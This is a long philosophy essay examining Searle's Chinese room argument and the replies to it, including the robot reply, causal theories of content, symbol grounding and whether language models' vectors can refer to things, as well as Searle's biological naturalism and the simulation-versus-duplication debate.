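
Researchers at Yale suggested to Searle that Schank's program failed to understand because it had no contact with restaurants. They proposed putting a computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. The program would make the robot do something very like perceiving, walking, hammering nails, eating and drinking. They said such a robot would have genuine understanding and other mental states.

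Searle observed that the robot reply gives up strong AI, because it adds causal relations with the outside world to the program. He also thought these additions would produce no understanding. He imagined himself in the computer's place inside the robot, matching Chinese symbols by rules as before. Some of the symbols come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors in the robot's legs and arms, but he doesn't know this. Searle concluded that he would have no thoughts about what was in front of the robot, and neither would the robot, since it moves only "as a result of its electrical wiring and its program".

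When the robot stands in front of a horse, the man inside it receives a symbol, and Searle is surely right that the man doesn't know the symbol has anything to do with horses. But the man is only one part of the robot, so his ignorance doesn't settle what the whole robot represents, any more than it settled what the whole room understood.

Searle answered the systems reply by having the man memorise the rule book. That answer also fails against the robot, because the man cannot memorise a camera. In *Minds, Machines and Searle*, Harnad (1989), the cognitive scientist who edited the journal that published Searle's article, notes that a computer could replace a thermostat's controller but not its thermometer or the furnace. He agreed with Searle that moving symbols around is not enough for understanding, but held that the Chinese room argument does not work against a system that depends partly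 on other kinds of processes, such as turning light into a signal.

Searle could let the man look through the camera himself. The man might then work out which symbol goes with horses, as he worked out the sign for passing the salt in Dennett's example. But he would be learning from what he saw, and the case would no longer show what happens when somebody only follows rules.

### Searle's dilemma for Fodor

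Fodor defended the robot reply in a commentary called *Searle on what only brains can do* (1980). He agreed with Searle that running a program is not sufficient for intentionality, but he thought that a system's symbols would have content if they had the right causal links with things in the world.

Searle answered with the symbol for egg foo yung, a kind of omelette. Suppose that egg foo yung really does cause this symbol to appear in the room. The man has no way of knowing that, so for him the symbol remains a meaningless shape. Searle thought that to interpret it, the man would need something more, such as an awareness of the causal relation between the symbol and the food. But anyone who adds this awareness is explaining intentionality by symbols, causes and intentionality. Searle put the result as a dilemma:

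- If the man doesn't learn what the symbol means from its connection with egg foo yung, the connection adds nothing to the symbol.
- If he does learn what it means, the connection matters only because it has produced a new state in him, one with content, in addition to the cause and the symbol.

Searle concluded that the cause and the symbol together do not amount to meaning in either case. Fodor had replied to such examples that a link running through a man in a robot's head is not the right kind, though he admitted that he could not say what the right kind was. Searle answered that it is any kind of causation sufficient to produce content in the agent, such as a visual experience, a memory or a belief. Fodor probably would not have disputed this, but it did not help him, because he wanted to explain content without mentioning it.

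In the first half of the dilemma, Searle argues that the symbol has no meaning for the man because he doesn't learn what connects it with the world. As Searle states it, this step seems to assume that a symbol has meaning for an agent only if the agent knows that connection. That can't be true of every state with content. An awareness that egg foo yung causes the symbol is itself about egg foo yung. If that awareness had content only because of a further awareness of its own causes, the further awareness would need another, and so on without end, so nobody could think about anything.

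Searle doesn't apply such a requirement to people. Nora can think about horses without knowing anything about her nerve cells or how horses affect them. Searle needs some other reason to apply it to the robot, and the man's position makes this easy to overlook. The man looks at the symbols and wonders what they mean, but in Fodor's theory nobody reads the symbols of thought. A person thinks about egg foo yung partly because the symbol for it occurs and functions in her brain.

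Elsewhere in the exchange, Searle required only that a system be able to attach a meaning to its symbols. This requirement is more reasonable, but it is no longer enough to refute Fodor, who claimed that the right causal link attaches the meaning. The man's failure to attach a meaning refutes that claim only if the symbols belong to him rather than to the robot.

The second half of Searle's dilemma assumes that content must be something further that the causal link produces. A causal theorist can instead say that a state's being about egg foo yung consists in its having the right causes, just as being a sunburn consists in being skin damage caused by the sun. Damage from a lamp could leave skin in exactly the same condition and still not be a sunburn, even though the sun adds no separate ingredient to the damage it causes. The comparison doesn't prove that content works like this, but the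 dilemma doesn't rule it out.

Searle's stronger objection was to ask which causal links were the right ones. Fodor had no answer in 1980, and his later theory fits badly with what he had said about the man in the robot. In Searle's story, the camera produces the egg foo yung symbol before the man touches it. If a badly lit pancake would also produce the symbol, but only because egg foo yung does, the symbol meets the condition of asymmetric dependence regardless of who handles it afterwards. Fodor would then have to accept that the symbol means egg foo yung, even though the man doesn't know that it does. This is less strange than it sounds, because the symbol could have that meaning without the robot believing anything about egg foo yung. For the robot to have such beliefs, the symbol would also have to combine with others in the ways that beliefs do.

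### Inner and outer causes

Searle had a more general reason for rejecting outside causes. When he looks at a tree, he said, light from it strikes his eyes and sets off a series of firings in his nerve cells, including cells in the visual cortex that respond to particular kinds of stimulus. Together these firings cause a visual experience, which has content because it is correct only if a tree is there. If the same firings occurred with no tree in front of him, he would be hallucinating, but he thought the experience could be exactly the same. So the inner causes are enough for the experience and its content, and the outer cause matters only to whether he really sees a tree.

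Searle took the argument further by imagining a brain in a vat, kept alive outside a body and stimulated artificially. He said that if he were such a brain, he could have exactly the same mental states, although most of his beliefs would be false. He concluded that the operation of the brain, and not the impact of the outside world, matters for content, "in at least one important sense of 'content'".

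The hallucination is a problem only for the view that a state is about whatever is currently causing it. For Dretske, what a state is about depends on a period of learning, for Millikan on a history of usefulness, and for Fodor on what would cause the state in various circumstances. All three can agree that a man who has often seen trees could hallucinate one. A brain that has always been in a vat is a harder case, because its states never had any connection with trees. Searle takes it as obvious that such a brain could still have beliefs about them. Putnam later argued that it could not, because its word "tree" would have no connection with trees.

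Putnam's best-known argument against views like Searle's uses Twin Earth, where the liquid that passes for water is not H₂O but another compound, XYZ. He set the story in 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry of water. Oscar lives on Earth, and his twin on Twin Earth is exactly like him. (Human bodies contain water, but this makes no difference to the argument.) Each looks at a glass and thinks, in the same words, that it contains water. The argument then runs:

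1. Oscar and his twin are alike on the inside.
2. Oscar's belief is true only if the glass contains H₂O, and his twin's only if it contains XYZ.
3. Beliefs that are true in different conditions have different contents.
4. So what is inside a person does not fix the content of that person's beliefs.

A causal theorist can easily explain this by saying that H₂O has caused Oscar's "water" thoughts and XYZ has caused his twin's. Someone might deny the second step and say that both men are thinking of any clear, drinkable liquid. But if a traveller brought a glass of XYZ to Earth and chemists analysed it, most of us would say that it was not water.

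Searle replied in *Intentionality* that meanings are still in the head. Oscar uses "water" to mean whatever has the same structure as the stuff that causes this very experience. His twin's thought has the same form, but "this very experience" refers to a different experience with a different cause. So the two thoughts can be true in different conditions, and each man's thought determines its own conditions.

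This reply is consistent, but it still gives the external cause a large role. Searle agrees that the liquid in the rivers helps to determine what would make Oscar's belief true, but only because Oscar's thought already refers to the cause of his experience. He required something similar of the man with the egg foo yung symbol, who must somehow represent the causal link before it can matter. It is doubtful that every thinker meets this condition. A small child can want water without having any thought about what causes her experiences, unless perception includes such thoughts from the start, as Searle seems to hold.

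On Searle's view, a brain could have beliefs even if it spent its whole life in a vat. This implies, though he did not stress it, that being cut off from the world does not by itself prevent a computer from having beliefs. He therefore has to explain a computer's lack of beliefs by what goes on inside it.

### Harnad's grounding problem

Harnad compared a purely symbolic program to someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. The learner looks up one string of characters, finds only more strings, and can go on forever without learning what any of them stands for. Harnad called the question of how symbols can get their meaning from anything other than more symbols the symbol grounding problem. He separated it from the question of how anybody comes to experience symbols as meaningful, which he thought was part of the problem of consciousness.

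Harnad's solution was to connect some of the symbols to nonsymbolic processes. The word "horse" is arbitrarily related to horses, since any other sound would do, whereas the image of a horse on a retina is physically related to the horse and preserves some of its shape. Harnad held that a computer's permanent connections to sensors and motors fix certain interpretations of its states, so nobody is free to read them as being about something else. In his view, a system earns the same credit for having a mind as other people do if it passes what he called the Total Turing Test, which covers everything a person can do in the world as well as conversation.

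Sensors narrow the possible interpretations. Numbers from a thermometer, for example, are more plausibly about the weather than about a game of chess. But sensors don't solve the disjunction problem. If a horse and a badly lit cow produce the same signal in a robot's camera, we can't tell from the wiring alone that the robot has mistaken the cow for a horse. Harnad's account of sensors needs something like the theories of Dretske, Fodor or Millikan to be complete.

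### What could connect a language model with the world

A language model works with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, rather than with symbols and explicit rules. It turns each word or part of a word into a vector and estimates what comes next in the text. Training adjusts the model to make the actual next piece more probable. Words that people use in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The vectors are therefore less arbitrary than the characters in Harnad's dictionary, but if the model was trained only on text, they still reflect only how words are used with other words.

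Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how such vectors could be about anything outside the text. They found that researchers used the word "grounding" for five different things:

- referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about;
- sensorimotor grounding, a connection with perception and movement;
- relational grounding, the connections between a word and other words;
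- communicative grounding, the way people in a conversation make sure they understand one another;
- epistemic grounding, a connection with stored knowledge.

They argue that the problem is about the first of these and that some language models can solve it. They do not claim that the models understand anything or have mental states.

Text gives a model an indirect causal connection with things. Horses cause people to write about horses, and this writing affects the model. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that this chain may be worryingly long but is still causal. They add that representation doesn't always require the thing represented to be the cause. In an example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe, a barometer represents a coming storm although the storm does not cause the reading, since a fall in air pressure causes both.

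Other philosophers emphasise the history of the words. According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's inputs are not bare shapes, because people have used them to refer to things. We can talk about Napoleon without having met him because we learned his name from people who learned it from others, in a chain that leads back to him. Koch argues that the names in a model's output can inherit their reference in the same way.

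This may well show that the word "horse" in a model's answer refers to horses, but it shows less about the model's inner states. A printed weather report also inherits its meaning from people, and nobody thinks the paper believes it will rain. Text-only models also have trouble meeting Fodor's and Dretske's conditions. A state that occurs when a model reads "there is a horse in the field" doesn't guarantee that there is a horse, because the sentence may come from a novel, or from Nora. And horses affect such a model only through words, so they could not set off the state if the word "horse" did not. The word, however, might still set it off even if no horse had ever led anyone to write it. By Fodor's test, the state would be about the word rather than the animal. A defender could borrow Fodor's reply about appearances if the same state also responds to "mare", to the French "cheval" and to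 descriptions of an animal that people ride, since no single word would then be essential.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a highly intelligent octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns to imitate one of the islanders in small talk, but it has never seen anything on land. Bender and Koller claim that when an islander describes a catapult she has just invented, the octopus can't understand what she means. Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure what the octopus can represent. They point out that scientists form hypotheses about particles they can't see, and that a clever enough octopus, or language model, could form hypotheses about whatever is producing the messages.

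Scientists, however, can describe invisible particles in terms they already understand, such as motion and position. The octopus would have to work out the meaning of all the words for things on land from the pattern of messages. Goldstein and Levinstein concede, in discussing a different theory, that several sets of things may share one structure, so a matching structure can't by itself settle which of them a state is about. The causal chain might settle it, if the right pattern of objects produced the pattern in the text. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) proposes, along these lines, that a model's outputs need only the right patterns of words occurring together, caused in the right way, to have meaning. It does not offer a detailed solution, and Fodor could not specify what "in the right way" means.

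Models may also borrow their meanings. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that they get round the grounding problem without solving it. The person who writes that snow is white has nerve cells that respond to snow, so the text has meaning before any model receives it. On this account, a model can only subtract from that meaning, by making things up. This last claim is too strong, because a model that draws a true conclusion nobody had written down has added something, even if every word of the conclusion has a borrowed meaning. Rhee takes a more moderate position. Human practice shapes language, and training turns the relations in language into stable patterns inside the model, which then affect what it writes. Rhee thinks that a model may refer to things in this derivative way, though not as people do.

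Human feedback adds a process of selection to the causal chain. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually have people rate its answers, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière argued in 2023 that models trained this way were particularly good candidates for referential grounding. According to Rhee's summary of the 2026 version of their paper, a model's inner states must have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a process of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. This is close to Millikan's theory, with training in place of evolution. Goldstein and Levinstein think the comparison is sound, although training changes a model in a definite direction while mutations are random.

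Training on text alone selects whatever helps to predict the next word, and predicting a false sentence counts as much as predicting a true one. When people reward a model for getting its facts right, they may select inner states because those states match the world. But if a rater looking at a photograph of Nora's cow also takes it for a horse, the model is rewarded for answering "horse", so perhaps the states have the function of matching what raters think. On Millikan's theory, their function depends on why they usually earned their reward. The explanation will involve horses if raters generally checked the facts and got them right, but it need not if they mostly rewarded answers that sounded plausible.

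Images give a model a shorter causal route to horses than words do, since light from a horse can affect a camera with no writer in between. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that sceptics would gain little by winning the argument about text-only models, because other models already combine text with images. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that images are either necessary or sufficient for grounding. If a model is trained to predict which pictures and captions belong together, the resulting states may have only the function of matching them. Searle also thought that a camera feed could be just one more kind of input, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think the right history could make it more than that.

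They say the same about having a body. A robot with a camera and legs could walk through a field for years without its states acquiring the function of tracking anything, if nothing that happened there changed how it worked. Action helps when its success or failure shapes the states that guide it. Suppose a robot whose job is to saddle horses tries to saddle a cow at dusk. It fails, and its program changes so that it looks more closely in poor light. After many such corrections, its state would have the function of indicating horses, and taking a cow for a horse would be the robot's mistake as well as Nora's. If Searle's man were running the program, he would notice only that someone had revised his rules.

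## Searle's demand for causation from the bottom up

According to Searle, processes in the brain have the power to produce beliefs, and computers lack this power. He holds that a machine does not get it just by running a program.

### "Caused by and realized in"

Searle's position, which he calls biological naturalism, is that mental states are ordinary biological phenomena, like digestion and cell division. He opposes both dualism, which treats the mind as something separate from the physical world, and materialist theories such as functionalism, which he thinks leave out what is mental about the mind.

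Searle's model is the atomic theory of matter, which explains many features of large things by the behaviour of small ones. Bottom-up explanations do the same, but left-right explanations can also be about very small things. The table gives both kinds of explanation for the boiling pot and for the man who sees rain from his window.

| Explanation | Boiling water | The belief that it is raining |
|---|---|---|
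| Left-right, large scale | Somebody lit the flame, and later the water boiled | Rain fell outside the window, and the man came to believe that it was raining |
| Left-right, small scale | Burning gas passed energy to the water molecules, which then moved faster | Cells in the man's eyes sent signals that set off activity in other nerve cells |
| Bottom-up | The movement of the molecules makes the water boil | The activity of the nerve cells produces the belief |

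Functionalists define belief by causes and effects like those in the top row. Searle thinks such explanations are incomplete. He argues that if somebody explained diseases by the movements of the planets, and the explanation worked for diagnosis and cures, we would not accept it as complete until we understood the small-scale causes behind it. This is a reasonable demand on explanations, but functionalists can accept it, since they agree that every believer must have some mechanism that produces its beliefs.

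The term "bottom-up" comes from Searle's 1992 book. It does not appear in his 1980 article or his 1982 exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books. In those earlier texts he wrote about the brain's "causal powers" and described mental states as "caused by and realized in" the brain.

He explained both halves of this phrase in 1982. Thirst is caused by the brain because it results from the activity of nerve cells. It is realized in the brain because it is a real feature of the brain, although it can't be found by describing a single cell. Similarly, the microscopic structure of rubber makes a car tyre elastic, and the elasticity is a feature of the tyre, not a separate thing that the molecules give off. In the same way, no single nerve cell believes that it is raining, but many cells together produce the belief, which is a state of the brain.

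Searle distinguishes real mental states from two things people describe in similar words. A man may say that he is thirsty, that his lawn is thirsty, or that a French sentence means "I am very thirsty". Only the first statement reports a mental state. The French sentence has meaning only through the people who use it, like the printed weather report. The lawn has no thirst, and people just speak as if it did. Searle argues that anyone who rejects this distinction must credit a falling stone with a desire to reach the centre of the earth. McCarthy and Dennett can avoid that result, because ascribing desires to the stone does not help us predict what it does. But Searle worries about machines whose behaviour we can predict by ascribing beliefs to them, since these machines, like the lawn, might have no real mental states.

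### The steps of the demand

Searle's argument about machines has six steps:

1. Processes in human and some animal brains cause mental states, including beliefs.
2. Anything else that causes beliefs must therefore have a power to cause them that is equivalent to the brain's.
3. A program, as a set of formal rules, has only one power. When a machine runs it, each stage produces the next.
4. The machine's other physical powers do not belong to the program, because something without those powers could run the same program.
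5. The power to produce the next stage is not enough to produce beliefs.
6. A machine that has beliefs must therefore have more than a program. It must have further powers, equivalent to the brain's.

Searle thinks the second step follows trivially from the first. The third and fourth depend on what a program is. If both silicon chips and water pipes can run a program, the electrical properties of the chips cannot be part of the program.

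Functionalists dispute the fifth step. They think a belief consists largely in the way a state produces other states and behaviour, so a power to produce the next stage may be much of what a believer needs. Searle supports this step with the Chinese room argument, so any doubt about that argument is also a doubt about the step. His demand for further powers is therefore not a separate argument against functionalism. If the Chinese room shows that a program is not enough, the demand describes what is missing.

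Searle also objected to the popular comparison of the mind to a program and the brain to the computer that runs it. Mental states result from the operation of the brain, he wrote, but "the program is not in that way a product of the computer". An engineer can write the three rules of McCarthy's thermostat before anybody builds one, whereas the man's belief that it is raining would not exist without activity in his brain. Searle is right that the computer doesn't produce the rules, but supporters of strong AI identify the mind with the running of a program, which a computer does produce, so much of his contrast disappears.

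The six steps do not require a machine to be made of living cells. Searle allowed that Martians might have mental states even if their brains were made of different stuff. He compared this to asking whether a chemistry without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) wrote that silicon chips or vacuum tubes might also be able to think, and that if this is impossible, we do not know it yet. He told Pylyshyn that surgeons repairing a damaged brain could test whether silicon would do the work of the original tissue. He thought strong AI wrongly leaves nothing to test, because it implies that any material that can run the program will do.

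Searle was less cautious about some other materials. He denied that a system built from water pipes, wind, stones or toilet paper could have intentionality, because these are "the wrong kind of stuff". He called this an empirical claim too, but thought it was obvious. Searle (1998) made a similar argument about consciousness: brains cause it, and elbows, livers, television sets and commercial computers do not, so features that only brains have must be essential to explaining it.

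Comparing cases this way works well when we already know which things lack the effect. Nobody doubts that elbows lack it, but people disagree about whether computers do, so putting computers on the list requires other evidence. Searle also admitted that neither he nor anyone else knew how the brain produces mental states. Without knowing what the power is, he could hardly have tested whether water pipes lack it. His confidence that they do seems to rest on the intuition he used in the Chinese room.

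### Three meanings of "equivalent powers"

How much Searle demands of a machine depends on what he means by powers equivalent to the brain's. He could mean all the brain's powers, a minimum of the relevant ones, or whatever powers are enough to produce mental states.

Requiring a machine to have all the brain's powers would be far too strict. A human brain uses sugar and oxygen, releases hormones and absorbs alcohol. If a machine needed every one of these powers, almost nothing except another brain could believe anything. But a brain can have powers that contribute nothing to its beliefs. Artificial hearts pump blood without containing muscle. Searle (1993) made the same point about flight in *The Failures of Computationalism*, noting that aeroplanes need no feathers but must share birds' power to overcome gravity.

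The second possibility is a threshold of causal power. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, Searle asked for "relevant causal powers at least equivalent" to those of brains. The word "relevant" excludes powers like absorbing alcohol, and "at least" allows a machine to have more power than it needs. The threshold must be lower than the full power of a human brain, because Searle credits dogs with mental states.

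Engineers can state such a threshold for flight. If L is the lift on an aircraft and W is its weight, the aircraft can stay in the air in steady, level flight only if the lift supports the weight:

L ≥ W

An aircraft that weighs 600,000 newtons needs at least 600,000 newtons of lift, whatever its wings are made of. A threshold for belief would be just as informative if someone could say what to measure. Searle could not, and he left that question to neuroscience.

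On the weakest reading, a machine that produces beliefs must have some power that is enough to produce them. This is true, but it doesn't exclude any machine. A functionalist can agree, and add that the right pattern of causes and effects has this power. In his 1990 letter Searle adopted something very close to this reading. He wrote that if brains cause mental states, then anything else that causes them must share with brains the power to do so, and added, "I hope that sounds tautological, because it is."

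The weak reading is also the only one that follows from Searle's premise, which is only that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality, not that they are necessary. A flame can boil a pot of water, but so can a vacuum pump, which works at room temperature by lowering the air pressure above the water rather than by heating it. The two need have nothing in common except the power to make water boil. Likewise, a machine might produce beliefs by a process that has nothing else in common with the brain's.

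MacQueen (1990), in *Not a trivial consequence*, disputed Searle's description of this step as trivial. Searle (1990) replied in *The causal powers of the brain*, subtitled "The necessity of sufficiency". The subtitle fits his letter of the same year. In his view, a machine with mental states must have something sufficient to produce them, but this need not be what the brain has.

Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, accuses Searle of using the phrase about equivalent powers in more than one sense. It would be a serious mistake to defend the demand as a tautology and then use a stronger version to exclude computers, but Searle avoids this in his careful statements. There he uses the Chinese room to argue that programs are not enough for thought, and the tautology adds only that a thinking machine must have whatever is enough. He goes further when he says that intentionality is as likely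 to depend on specific biochemistry as milk production is. A tautology cannot support this claim, because it is a guess about which powers are relevant.

Two of Searle's critics asked what a brain and a very different machine could have in common. John Marshall, a commentator on the 1980 article, wondered how Searle could recognise a silicon mind without an abstract description that fitted both it and us. The biologist John Maynard Smith, replying to Searle's 1990 letter, asked what consciousness could depend on if, as Searle held, it depended on neither what the units were made of nor how they were arranged.

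Searle could answer with the example of flight. Birds and aeroplanes are made of different materials, but the air pushes both upwards. The term "lift" is abstract because it applies whatever the wings are made of, yet it describes a physical force rather than a pattern of symbols. A computer can simulate a flight correctly without producing any lift. Brains and some silicon machines might likewise share a physical power that a program cannot guarantee.

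But Searle never identified anything that produces belief the way lift produces flight. In a 1997 letter to The New York Review of Books, the philosopher David Chalmers complained that saying brains cause consciousness states the problem and leaves open which properties of the brain are responsible. Searle can argue that programs are insufficient without knowing what produces belief, but no one can use his demand to judge a particular machine without that knowledge.

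### Haugeland's demon

The American philosopher John Haugeland tried to separate understanding from the powers of nerve cells. He imagined a Chinese-speaking woman whose nerve cells have a thin coating that prevents them from firing. A creature called Searle's demon stimulates the cells as if they had fired, and the woman still understands Chinese. Haugeland argued that the right causal powers now belong to the demon, which understands only English, and no longer to her cells.

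Searle replied that the woman's cells still have the right powers and just need some help. If somebody had to massage his head to wake him in the morning, he said, that would not show that his brain lacked the capacity for consciousness. The demon acts on the cells themselves. If the demon reproduces the causes at a low enough level, rather than merely describing them, it will also reproduce their effects.

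This is a sensible reply, but in making it Searle concedes that the woman's cells don't need the power to pass on signals, provided something else stimulates them at the right times. In a healthy brain, nerve cells set one another off. Hers can't, and Searle agrees that she may understand Chinese anyway. The overall pattern of activity might still matter, and so might whatever happens inside each cell when the demon stimulates it. If the pattern is enough, the functionalists are right, so Searle needs something in the cells to matter as well. It may, but the example gives no evidence that it does.

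The demon, like the man in the Chinese room, knows no Chinese. Searle accepts that this doesn't stop the woman from understanding it, so he can't conclude that a system lacks understanding just because its operator doesn't understand. He has to rely instead on the fact that the demon works on nerve cells while the man works on symbols.

### Dennett on the power to control behaviour

Dennett thought that the only powers of the brain that matter for having a mind are its powers to control the body. In his 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that a computer connected to the right equipment can make out pay cheques, guide a nuclear missile or control an oil refinery, and that it really controls the refinery rather than simulating control. He called such abilities control powers.

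According to Dennett, Searle had admitted in conversation that a program on a silicon chip could in principle duplicate all the brain's control powers, and so could a computer made of beer cans if it were fast enough. Either machine could control everything a human body did. The body would pick up an umbrella when it rained, and explain why if asked. Searle held that the body might still have no mind, because the machine might lack some further power.

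Dennett asked where the effects of this further power could appear. They would not appear in behaviour, since the machine already produces all the right behaviour, including what the body says about its own feelings. If they appeared only in a person's awareness of his own mind, they would hardly seem physical, and scientists should be able to detect any physical effects. Dennett did not believe in any such power. He compared a mind to food, arguing that anything that saves people from starving, helps them grow, tastes good and has all the other relevant powers of food is food. He thought an artificial brain with all the brain's control powers would likewise give a body a mind, in the only sense of the word he found intelligible.

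Searle answered by comparing a steam locomotive with an electric one. Both can pull the same train at the same speed over the same distance, but they work on different principles. In his view, two systems could likewise behave identically even though only one of them has mental states.

This answers Dennett's suspicion that the further power is not physical. An engineer who looked inside the two locomotives would find the boiler in one and the electric motor in the other. Similarly, the further effects might occur inside the brain, where instruments could find them, even if they made no difference to behaviour.

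The comparison gives weaker support to the claim that one of the systems could lack a mind. Both engines are locomotives, and both really pull the train. We call something a locomotive because of what it does, and a steam engine because of how it works. Functionalists think "belief" is more like "locomotive", while Searle needs it to be more like "steam engine". His example shows that we have words of both kinds, but he needs another reason to class "belief" with "steam engine". The most obvious one is a link between belief and consciousness.

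In his response to Searle's 1993 article, Harnad raised the more practical worry that if only some of the brain's powers are relevant, researchers need a way to tell which. He suggested building a system that can do everything a person can do, on the assumption that the powers it needs for this are probably the relevant ones. He found it unlikely that creatures without minds could have done just as well as we have. He pointed out that evolution could not have favoured us over such creatures, because natural selection depends only on how well creatures survive and reproduce.

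Searle can reply that evolution's way of doing something need not be the only way. Evolution gave birds feathers, but helicopters fly without them. Similarly, our ancestors could have come to do what they did by having minds, even if a mindless machine could do the same. Searle also thought that Harnad confused the evidence for a mind with the mind itself. He said that supposing the science of the mind is about behaviour is like supposing physics is about meter readings.

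Yet researchers looking for the relevant powers need some evidence. Searle explained that we credit dogs and apes with mental states because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because we can see that they are made of similar stuff to ourselves, with eyes, a nose and skin. A silicon machine might behave in the right way, but it wouldn't be made of similar stuff. Even a patient with a silicon repair in her brain couldn't settle the question by telling us what she believed. If the silicon had the control powers of the tissue it replaced, she would say the same thing whether or not the silicon helped to produce a belief. Searle called his question about silicon testable, but he did not describe a test that would overcome this difficulty.

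### Whether belief can be caused by what it consists of

A cause and its effect are usually separate things, as a fire is separate from the smoke it causes. But Searle says that nerve cells cause a belief and that the belief is a feature of the brain those cells make up. Some critics think he has confused causing something with constituting it, which means being what it consists of. Five coins in a purse make the number of coins odd, but they do not cause it to be odd. Likewise, perhaps the movement of molecules does not cause water to be liquid, because being liquid consists in having molecules that move like that.

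Searle replied to such doubts that higher-level features of this kind are very common in nature. He thought the behaviour of molecules causes water to be liquid and a table to be solid. Whether this is right depends partly on what "cause" means. The behaviour of the molecules certainly explains why water flows, and slowing them down enough turns it to ice. Calling this causation does little harm, as long as nothing important depends on distinguishing it from constitution.

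In 1993, however, Searle used this distinction against the systems reply. Supporters of that reply can argue that a whole system might understand Chinese although no part of it does, just as water is liquid although no single molecule is. Searle answered that molecules cause water to be liquid, whereas strong AI claims that understanding consists in running the right program, not that the program causes understanding as a further effect.

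Searle describes strong AI correctly, but his contrast between causing understanding and constituting it is hard to maintain. He himself says that liquidity is both caused by the molecules and realized in them. A supporter of strong AI could likewise say that understanding is both caused by the steps of a running program and realized in them. Searle would need to show that these steps cannot produce a feature of the whole system, and his opponents' use of the word "constitute" does not show that.

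Other critics accept that molecules make water liquid but doubt that the brain produces the mind in a comparable way. Robinson (2023), in *Searle and Subjectivity*, discusses the objection that we can see why moving molecules make a liquid, but not why active nerve cells should produce pain. McGinn, in *Searle on Mind and Brain*, also asks whether the two relations are alike. A review of Searle's 1992 book in The New York Review of Books explains that scientists could identify an object's heat with the motion of its molecules because they had set aside how heat feels to us. They can't set aside such effects on the mind when the mind is what they want to explain.

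These objections are strongest for pain and other feelings. The comparison with liquids works much better for belief if a belief is a causal role, as functionalists think. To be liquid is to flow and take the shape of a container, and we can see why water, mercury and olive oil do this once we know how their molecules move. Neuroscientists might similarly discover how nerve cells respond to rain, combine this response with a desire to stay dry and move an arm towards an umbrella. A functionalist would say that they had then explained the belief that it is raining. Searle's comparison therefore suits functionalism rather well, but if a belief is more than its role, as he thinks, liquidity gives us little idea of how the brain could produce it.

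Searle also has to explain how a belief affects the body. *Non-Reductive and Non-Eliminative Physicalism?* notes that his discussion of the boiling pot hardly mentions causation from the top down, in which a feature of the whole affects the parts. Maynard Smith gave the example of a man who pulls his hand out of a flame. Processes in the man's brain cause both his pain and the movement of his hand, and Maynard Smith did not think the pain was an additional cause. In his 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, Searle said there was no philosophical puzzle here once we see that consciousness is a physical feature of the brain, as solidity is of a table. This is much like the comparison of role and realizer to red and scarlet, and it seems a good answer here too.

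### Simulated storms and real milk

Searle often accused supporters of strong AI of confusing simulation with duplication. He argued that a computer simulation of a fire does not burn the neighbourhood down, and a simulation of photosynthesis produces no sugar. He saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

He later applied the point to cocaine, which interferes with the way the brain reabsorbs norepinephrine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. In his 1990 letter, Searle imagined copying this process with beer cans for the cells and ping-pong balls for the chemical. In the 1993 version, messenger boys in a gymnasium stand for the norepinephrine molecules, desks stand for the receptors, and wicked witches who push the boys away stand for cocaine. Searle said no neurobiologist would believe that the beer cans felt a cocaine high, however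 accurate the model, and he expected nobody to believe it of the gymnasium.

Wilensky objected that a simulation need not lose every property of the thing it simulates. For example, a storm simulated in a laboratory by spraying water from a hose would still make people wet. He argued that the simulation has to preserve only the property we are interested in. A computer simulation will not understand if understanding is a physical process like rain or digestion, but if understanding is essentially a logical or symbolic activity, a simulation that preserves its logical properties will literally understand. Wilensky added that a computer could fool most people into thinking it understood, but could not fool anyone into thinking it had made sugar. He took this as a sign that the ordinary idea of understanding does not involve biology.

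His main point is correct. The simulated storm proves nothing about belief unless we already know that belief is like a storm. His remark about fooling people is weaker. A wax apple can fool people, but that does not show that our idea of an apple has nothing to do with biology.

Searle rejected the common argument that computers, unlike the weather, resemble the mind because they process information as brains do. He thought that this argument relied on two meanings of "information". People who do arithmetic or read stories know what the symbols mean, and he argued that a computer does not process information in that sense. It can print "4" when somebody asks for two plus two, but it does not know that "4" means four. He granted that a computer processes information in a looser sense, but said that stomachs, typewriters and hurricanes do too.

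This answers anyone who equates thinking with processing information, but functionalists require more. They require states that respond to evidence, support one another and combine with desires to guide action, and a hurricane has no such states. Information in their sense could therefore be more than Searle's loose kind without presupposing a mind, although he would deny that it amounts to belief.

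Searle also thought that strong AI made the mind a strange exception in biology. Its supporters accept that digestion, cell division and photosynthesis depend on particular chemical processes, but they think cognition can happen in any material that runs the right program. He called this a hidden form of dualism because it separates the mind from the physical properties of the brain. The label is misleading, because multiple realizability does not make belief non-physical. Clocks can be made of wood or steel, and keeping time is still a physical process.

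The mind would also be less of an exception than Searle's examples suggest. Lactation and photosynthesis make substances, so they naturally depend on chemistry. But living things also fly and pump blood, and machines do both with quite different materials. Belief seems closer to these activities than to milk, since it is not a substance. Even so, an autopilot program cannot fly without a real aircraft. For Searle, a believing machine would likewise need more than a program: it would need some equivalent of the brain's biological processes. Many functionalists would say that sensors, motors and the right internal organisation are enough.

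## Whether a running program has causal structure of its own

When a computer runs a program, electrical processes in its circuits cause each step. A functionalist can therefore ask why these processes do not already count as small-scale causes of the machine's larger states. Searle later held that these larger states are not really there, because a machine computes only in the sense that its users interpret it as computing.

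### Intrinsic and observer-relative

In his 1980 response to his commentators, Searle called the intentionality of real mental states intrinsic. If Carter believes he can win the election, his belief is about the election whatever anyone else thinks. Statements about what a sentence means are observer-relative. They are about the intentionality of the people who use the sentence, so Searle did not think they described a second kind of intentionality.

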